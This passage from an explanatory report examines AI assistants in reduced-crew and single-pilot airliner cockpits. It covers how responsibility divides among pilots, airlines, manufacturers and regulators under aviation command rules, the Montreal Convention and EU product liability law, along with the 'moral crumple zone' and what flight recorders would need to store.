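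In a two-pilot cockpit, a worried colleague can ask a question, listen to the answer and take over. A machine would have to decide from its own evidence that the pilot was unfit, and then stop that person from interfering with the controls. This makes the problem of accidental overrides harder, because the software may be unable to distinguish a confused pilot pulling on the stick from a healthy pilot fighting a false takeover.

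In extended minimum-crew operations, designers can largely avoid this problem. The machine only needs to hold the aircraft steady and wake the other pilot, who can judge whether their colleague is fit to fly. A false alarm then only interrupts that pilot's sleep.

In single-pilot operations nobody on board can make that judgement. One proposal is to have a pilot on the ground supervise several flights and help when needed. This depends on a secure and reliable radio link, and on a person who may go from boredom to a crisis within seconds. Giving every flight its own ground pilot would reduce the second problem but save nothing on salaries. Rutten and colleagues therefore conclude that an airliner with one pilot would have to be able to fly almost entirely by itself, including choosing an airport and landing. The pilot would mostly watch, and would make the unforeseen decisions that the machine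 couldn't. Those are the hardest decisions, and the pilot would face them suddenly and alone, perhaps after hours of inactivity.

### The dispute over smaller crews

Supporters of smaller crews expect them to ease a shortage of pilots. CORDIS, describing the EU research project RESPONSE, links assistants for reduced crews to the growing worldwide demand for pilots. But medical rules could shrink the benefit by excluding some of the most experienced pilots. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, summarises a finding that pilots over 60 could not be certified for long flights with reduced crews without a new way of assessing their medical risk.

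They would also save on pay and training, but only if the law changed. Rutten and colleagues, who assume that the legal limits on pilots' working hours will stay the same, expect extra equipment and training costs and no clear economic benefit. The European Cockpit Association believes the real aim is to stretch those limits by counting in-flight rest. Some pilots in the A350 experiment also worried about this. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because one pilot had rested, waking that pilot early might force the crew to divert, so the pilot flying might put off asking for help. An assistant that automatically woke the resting pilot after certain alerts would relieve the pilot flying of that decision.

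The strongest safety argument for an assistant is that it monitors every instrument continuously without tiring, whereas the A320 experiment suggests that a lone pilot does tire. Critics reply that pilot and machine may share a source of error. Suppose a lone pilot makes 100 mistakes and a checker normally catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 10. If 30 of the mistakes come from a false reading that the checker also relies on, it catches none of those and 63 of the other 70, leaving 37. But two human pilots aren't fully independent either, since they read the same displays and have the same training. Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls when it stalled, while the captain was resting.

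Supporters also point out that equipment has already replaced the airliner's navigator, radio operator and flight engineer. Pechlivanis and colleagues attribute the success of those changes to gradual introduction and careful measurement of workload, and suggest starting with cargo flights and simple routes. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because each of those changes still left two pilots to check each other.

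Some business jets already fly with one pilot, but on 28 September 2026 the US regulator, the FAA, announced that it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that over 18 years, when flown by a single pilot, these aircraft had about twice the accident rate of comparable Citations certified for one. The FAA had to make assumptions about how many pilots were on board, and it also found poor training and falsified records, so the cockpit design can't explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that removing a pilot from an aircraft built for two is riskier than designing for one from the start.

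EASA now plans to focus on a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. It would consider smaller crews only after the technology had shown a safety benefit on flights with two pilots. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association sees the idea of single-pilot airliners as stalled for now. Neither EASA nor ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, appears to have approved smaller crews for large airliners since.

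This order makes sense because it lets airlines collect evidence while a second pilot is still there to catch the assistant's mistakes. The assistant could run silently on ordinary flights and record each time it would have challenged the pilot flying. Researchers could compare that record with what the pilot monitoring noticed, and count the mistakes that only the human caught. Emergencies would be too rare on these flights to provide much of the evidence, so researchers would also need simulator trials with startled pilots flying alone.

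## Who is responsible when the pilot and the assistant share an emergency

In the A350 experiment, the captains remained responsible for the flight while they rested outside the cockpit, and even while the rules barred them from taking part in decisions. Responsibility is harder to settle when an assistant advises or acts, partly because the term "responsibility" covers four questions that can have different answers.

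Command is the authority to give orders and make the final decision. Legal liability means having to pay compensation or, in a criminal case, face punishment. Professional accountability means having to explain one's conduct to an employer or regulator, with the possibility of losing one's job or licence. Moral blame depends on what people knew, what they could have done, and whether they had good reasons for what they did.

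Suppose a captain is asleep when the first officer follows an assistant's bad advice, and a passenger is hurt. The captain is still in command. The airline owes the passenger compensation, and the first officer has to explain the decision. But most of the blame may belong to a manager who put the assistant into service after seeing it give the same bad advice in trials.

### The commander's powers

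ICAO's *Annex 2 — Rules of the Air* (2005) makes one person, the pilot in command, responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot in command therefore remains responsible after handing the controls to a colleague or an autopilot. The pilot in command also has final authority over the aircraft, and may depart from the rules when absolutely necessary for safety.

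The US rule, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), is similar. Under it, the pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

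European rules make emergency action a duty as well as a power. Under EASA's *Essential requirements for air operations* (2018), a pilot in command must take any action they consider necessary when an emergency endangers the flight. If the action breaks a local rule, they must tell the local authority without delay.

A more detailed European rule extends the emergency power to a pilot to whom the commander has delegated the flight. Britain kept a version of this rule after leaving the EU, the UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander*. A first officer flying alone while the captain rests therefore seems to have the power that some participants in the A350 experiment were reluctant to use. But the power covers only emergencies that need an immediate decision, so a diversion that can wait fifteen minutes may not qualify.

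The commander's authority covers the people on board as well as the aircraft. A US airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the commander full authority over the other crew members. Under the UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.110 Authority of the commander*, the airline must take all reasonable measures to ensure that everyone on board obeys the commander's lawful commands. Software is neither a crew member nor a passenger, so neither rule requires it to obey the commander. An assistant installed in the aircraft comes under the commander's authority over the aircraft, but the commander can stop or overrule it only if engineers have built in a way to do so.

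In the United States, the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2023), a chapter of its manual for pilots, explains in a note that an emergency landing or descent system may take over and depart from the rules if the pilot is incapacitated. The regulation behind the note mentions only the pilot in command. The note does not fit the Autoland landing near Denver well, because both pilots were apparently conscious. If they were, they were still in command, and their own emergency authority allowed the aircraft to depart from the rules.

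The command rules give the commander authority but don't guarantee the means to use it. They assume that the commander can understand what is happening, decide what to do, and make the aircraft do it. European rules forbid crew members to work when fatigue or sickness makes them unfit, but a startled pilot can't stand down for ten seconds. The first Lion Air crew to face a faulty MCAS had full legal authority over an aircraft containing a function that nobody had told them about.

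### Who pays an injured passenger

On most international airline flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 governs a passenger's claim against the airline. The passenger has to show that an accident on board, or while getting on or off, caused death or bodily injury, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The airline can't avoid paying the first 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000) of each passenger's damages by showing that it was careful. It can avoid paying damages above that amount only if it proves that neither it nor its staff or agents were negligent, or that the harm was solely a third party's fault.

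Suppose a passenger's injuries cost 500,000 units. The airline owes the first 151,880 whether the pilot or the assistant made the mistake. It also owes the other 348,120 unless it can prove one of those defences. To show that nobody on its side was negligent, it might have to defend the pilot's decision to follow the assistant, its own choice of assistant, and how it trained pilots to use it. The Convention does not stop the airline from claiming money back from the manufacturer.

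The passenger can also sue the manufacturer. EU law on such claims is about to change under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive covers harm to people and takes account of products' digital features. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) adds that manufacturers are liable regardless of fault and that passengers can claim for psychological harm.

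Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from that date onwards. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set this start date by changing "after 9 December" in the original text to "after 8 December". In September, Baird (2026) counted three member states that had passed the necessary laws and twelve that had drafted them. Where a country is late, passengers may have difficulty relying on the new rules, because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does.

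An assistant on the market before that date stays under the old rules at first, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones. An assistant that engineers retrain every few months could therefore come under the new rules while the aircraft remains under the old ones.

The passenger still has to show that the assistant was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect or than the law required. Courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so a manufacturer can't count on an "advisory only" label for protection if startled pilots predictably do whatever the assistant recommends.

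An injured passenger could find it very hard to prove a defect in a language model. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes two features of the directive that should help: access to the manufacturer's evidence, and presumptions of defect and causation that the manufacturer can rebut. For example, a court will presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't hand over evidence the court ordered it to disclose. If a defect and a pilot's mistake both contributed to the injury, the manufacturer can't reduce the passenger's compensation by blaming the pilot.

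The directive doesn't help an airline recover the cost of a wrecked airliner. Recovery would depend on contracts and national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but abandoned it in 2025. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* notes that national laws, including those that put EU directives into effect, still govern liability.

The regulator that approved the assistant is less likely to pay damages. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court barred claims that the FAA had negligently certified aircraft, because Congress had protected this kind of official judgement from lawsuits. The FAA still answers to Congress and the public for its decisions.

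Developers can examine liability while a design is still easy to change. According to CORDIS, HAIKU's partners had assessed their startle assistant for safety, security, human factors and liability together by February 2024. Combining these assessments makes sense because one design choice can affect all four. For example, a button that cancels the assistant's help improves safety only if startled pilots can find it. If the manufacturer knows they can't, it will struggle to hold them responsible for not pressing it.

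### When the pilot follows wrong advice

Suppose an assistant misidentifies which engine is failing and tells the crew to shut down the healthy one. They do, the aircraft comes down short of the runway, and passengers are hurt. The airline owes them compensation under the Convention. The other questions of responsibility depend largely on whether the crew could have checked the advice.

European rules on reporting safety incidents protect "just culture", the principle that pilots should not be punished for decisions in line with their training and experience. The principle does not excuse gross negligence. A crew that skipped the required confirmation of the engine lever despite having time for it would have a weak defence. A pilot flying alone at 600 feet would have a much better one, especially if the display showed the wrong engine's name in red without indicating any uncertainty.

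The airline has to explain what it taught its pilots. If the assistant was right in every simulator session, the airline trained them to stop checking it, even if its manual required them to check. The manufacturer has to explain why the software didn't compare its conclusion with the engine readings available on board. The authority should be able to show why it believed that pilots would catch such mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' Hamburg scenario, most of the pilots who received only recommendations did not, even though none of them was dealing with a startling failure.

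The crew's decision to follow the advice may be the last mistake in the sequence, but people who had months to test the assistant usually deserve more blame than a crew that had twenty seconds to judge one of its answers.

### When the pilot rejects correct advice

A collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows what can happen when a crew doesn't follow a machine's correct instruction. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same height. The Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance equipment's instruction to climb. The freighter's crew were also descending, following their own equipment's instruction. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

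German investigators listed the Tupolev crew's descent among the immediate causes, along with the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. They also found that the international rules on the equipment were incomplete and partly contradictory, which left the crew without a clear rule on whether to obey the controller or the machine. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company.

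ICAO later clarified that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance equipment when its instructions conflict with a controller's. ICAO could set this rule because the equipment has a narrow task and coordinates with the other aircraft so that one climbs while the other descends. Under ICAO's rules, the pilot in command is still responsible for taking whatever action will best prevent a collision, including manoeuvres the equipment advises.

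A crew should be free to reject an assistant's choice of airport if they have a good reason, since the assistant may lack information that they have. Their decision should be judged by what they knew, how much time they had and how often the assistant had been right before, more than by whether the airport turned out to be the right choice. If most of the assistant's earlier alarms were false, a pilot who ignored a true one wouldn't necessarily have been careless.

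The airline has to compensate injured passengers here too, and their lawyers will probably use the pilot's rejection of the assistant's advice as evidence of negligence. This could encourage airlines to tell pilots to follow the assistant unless they can justify not doing so. The commander would formally keep final authority but would have to defend every use of it. The unions' worry about pilots acting to avoid blame is most convincing in this case.

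The manufacturer may still be responsible when the assistant's advice was correct. Pilots may have learned to ignore the assistant after frequent false alarms, or the one important fact may have been on a second page that nobody had time to open. The regulator should have asked for evidence both that the advice is good and that pilots notice and understand it under stress.

### When the pilot does not override in time

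In the third case, the assistant acts on a false reading and lowers the nose while the aircraft is close to the ground. The sudden movement startles the pilot, who has four seconds to stop it. The pilot is in command throughout, but this authority is of little use if an ordinary pilot needs six seconds to exercise it.

In Landman and colleagues' study, pilots took about twice as long to respond to a stall when they didn't expect it. A manufacturer that tested its override on pilots who knew what was coming might wrongly conclude that pilots had plenty of time to respond.

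Suppose the assistant wrongly takes control once in a million flights, and 30 per cent of startled pilots are too slow to stop it. The expected rate of failed overrides is:

1 in 1,000,000 × 0.30 = 3 in 10,000,000 flights

The manufacturer can calculate this rate before selling the assistant, so it can predict that some pilots will fail, even if it can't predict which pilots will be on those three flights. When one does fail, it makes little sense to treat the failure as that pilot's personal mistake. It is more useful for an inquiry to ask whether pilots with similar training would have managed it.

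The manufacturer is therefore in the weakest position in this case. The airline could share responsibility if it skipped the training that the safety case relied on or ignored earlier reports of false takeovers. If it did neither, it has its best chance of proving that the manufacturer was solely at fault, in which case it would not owe compensation above the Convention's limit. The authority would have to explain why it accepted the assumed response time. After the 737 MAX accidents, in which neither crew reacted as Boeing had assumed, no manufacturer or authority can claim that such a difference was unforeseeable.

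### What regulators ask of designers

Some rules already require designers to plan for human error. Paragraph 25.1302 of the European and American standards for large aircraft requires flight-deck equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously. The equipment must also let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make. Designers don't have to cover reckless or malicious acts, or errors of skill in manual flying.

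A language model would have trouble meeting the requirement for predictable behaviour. In AeroCopilotBench, the best model skipped steps that it had completed in other runs of the same task. Supplying the assistant as an app on the pilot's tablet probably wouldn't let a developer avoid the standard. Authorities don't certify portable apps as part of the aircraft, but European rules limit these apps to functions whose failure would have no more than a minor effect on safety, and choosing an emergency procedure would hardly qualify.

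The EU's AI Act also adds requirements, though indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The table compares these requirements with paragraph 25.1302 and with the topics that EASA's September 2026 paper suggested regulators should raise.

| Duty | Paragraph 25.1302 | AI Act's high-risk requirements | EASA's 2026 paper |
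|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Clear information and predictable behaviour | People overseeing the system can interpret its output | Explanations that suit the safety and operational context |
| Override | Crew can intervene in a way that suits the task | People can disregard, reverse or stop the system | Workable alerts, override and recovery, with training |
| Recording | None, since flight recorders have separate rules | The system automatically logs events throughout its lifetime | Ways to detect incidents, misuse and unexpected behaviour in service |

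The AI Act also requires designers to help people stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. This is a useful design goal but does little for a pilot with eight seconds left. EASA asks a more relevant question, whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also suggests asking who remains responsible for the decision in advanced automation, but doesn't answer that question.

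EASA is turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules in two stages. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it says contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports a three-month consultation and quotes EASA's aim to prepare for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming". The specifications are general and remain a proposal.

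EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would link them to existing aviation regulations, and Bailey reported that it would come in 2026. At the end of May, the latest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was an update to the aerodrome rules, and EASA's September paper describes only the first AI proposal. The second therefore doesn't appear to have been published by then, and any binding duties for cockpit assistants are still some time away.

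The second stage could greatly affect who is responsible. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the scope of the work, lists the rules on air operations, aircrew and airworthiness among those the agency intends to amend. The rules on command do not currently settle when a commander may rely on an assistant without checking it, or whether a pilot who rejects its advice has to give a reason. EASA could use the amendments to answer both questions.

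In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA plans to work within its existing safety rules where it can, introduce AI gradually, and gain experience with less risky uses first. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It is much easier to hold someone responsible for a fixed assistant, because engineers can test the same version that was on the aircraft.

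One of the principles in the FAA's roadmap is to avoid describing AI as if it were a person. A company that calls its assistant a "crew member" could give the impression that the software shares the blame. Software can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so a person or company has to be responsible. But the roadmap is a plan and sets no requirements for explanation, override or recording. Until the FAA adopts specific rules, a manufacturer has to agree with the agency on how an assistant will meet the general rules.

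### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. She compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

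One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators believed that it had closed. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes. She also discusses Air France 447, where attention to the pilots' errors can hide how automation contributed to their lack of practice and their confusion.

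The danger in cockpit assistance comes from designs that leave the pilot with formal authority but remove the practical means of using it. The pilot receives a recommendation without its reasons, has a few seconds to reject it, and is still responsible for the flight. The manufacturer can then describe every accident as a failure of supervision. It could also use the reassurance in its brochure that "the pilot remains in command at all times" as its first defence in court.

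Elish's argument rests on a close reading of a few cases and can't show how often operators are blamed for failures of automation. Pilots aren't always blamed. Nobody seriously blames the captain of Qantas Flight 72 for the dives, and in 2021 Boeing accepted liability to the families of those who died on the Ethiopian 737 MAX. But Boeing did so more than two years after the crash, once well-funded investigators had examined the design in detail. An accident involving a small aircraft and a faulty app might not be investigated as thoroughly.

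An operator in a moral crumple zone, who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, can still be at fault, though that doesn't excuse the company behind the system. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators criticised both the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber's poor safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and only the driver was convicted, after pleading guilty to endangerment.

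Defenders of the traditional rule reply that clear command saves lives, because people in an emergency need to know at once whose decision counts. One first officer in the A350 experiment kept flying towards Iceland while waiting for the captain, which shows how an uncertain division of authority can waste time. If pilots, engineers and airline managers all shared command, perhaps nobody would act soon enough. A commander who expects to answer for the flight also has a strong reason to question a doubtful recommendation.

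This is a good argument for having one commander, but not for blaming the commander for everything that goes wrong. The Montreal Convention already separates command from financial liability, because the airline pays the first part of a claim whoever made the mistake. Regulators could do something similar for professional accountability. Pilots would answer for decisions they had enough information, time and control to make properly, and designers would answer for situations in which a trained pilot lacked any of these.

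This might tempt pilots to claim they had too little time whenever a decision turned out badly, and manufacturers might add warnings to every recommendation so they could claim to have given enough information. Neither claim should succeed without evidence of what the pilot saw and when, and what the machine did in response.

### What the recorders would have to store

Airliners carry flight recorders that store flight data and cockpit sounds. Under the UK CAA's version of the European rule, the commander must make sure nobody switches them off in flight or deliberately erases them after an accident. But ordinary flight recorders don't necessarily capture what an assistant displayed or why it acted, and an assistant on a tablet may keep its only log on the tablet or on a company's server.

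An incomplete log can make a pilot look guilty. Suppose an assistant wrongly takes control at low altitude, and its log records only takeovers, disconnections and releases. The times in this table are invented.

| Seconds | Event | In the short log? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A false reading arrives, marked as valid | No |
| 0.3 | The assistant takes control and lowers the nose | Yes |
| 2.8 | The pilot pulls back, but the assistant treats this as a startle reflex and keeps control | No |
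| 4.5 | The last moment at which the aircraft can recover | No |
| 5.6 | The pilot presses the disconnect button | Yes |
| 5.8 | The assistant releases the controls | Yes |

The short log suggests that the pilot did nothing for 5.3 seconds and then acted 1.1 seconds too late. The complete record shows that the pilot opposed the machine 1.7 seconds before the deadline, and the machine overrode them. The flight recorder might show the stick moving, but not why the assistant ignored it. The recorder's clock also has to agree with the assistant's. If it ran two seconds ahead, the pilot's pull on the stick would appear to have come at 4.8 seconds, just after the last chance to recover.

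A useful record would include the data the assistant received, its software version, the limits on its authority at that moment, and every command it gave. For advice, the record would need the exact words or symbols, when they appeared and disappeared, and whether the pilot accepted, rejected or ignored them. If the assistant looked up passages in a manual, the record should show which ones. Investigators could then tell whether the search missed the right page or the model misread it. Arnold and colleagues could not determine this in their study of the wrong flap setting.

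The assistant has to save what it displayed, because engineers can't always reconstruct an answer later by giving a language model the same question. The model may answer differently the second time. If they ask it to explain its earlier answer, it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original mistake.

Storage isn't much of an obstacle. If the assistant recorded 500 values ten times a second, at four bytes each, it would need:

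500 × 10 × 4 = 20,000 bytes a second, or 72 megabytes an hour

Twenty-five hours of this would take up 1.8 gigabytes, far less than an ordinary phone can hold. Video of the displays would need more space, but the recorder could store their contents as data instead.

The pilot's data is a harder problem, because a record of startle could support the pilot's defence or help an airline argue that the pilot was unfit. As a compromise, after a normal flight the assistant could keep only its conclusion, such as "startle detected", with the time and confidence level. After an accident it would also keep the raw heart trace, because its first mistake might have been misreading that trace.

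The manufacturer should not hold the only copy of the data, because it would have the strongest interest in how the record is interpreted. If evidence were missing, a court could presume a defect, but that would help injured passengers more than a pilot facing the loss of a licence. A crash-protected recorder on board would let accident investigators retrieve the data first and then give the pilot, the airline and the manufacturer access to the same record.
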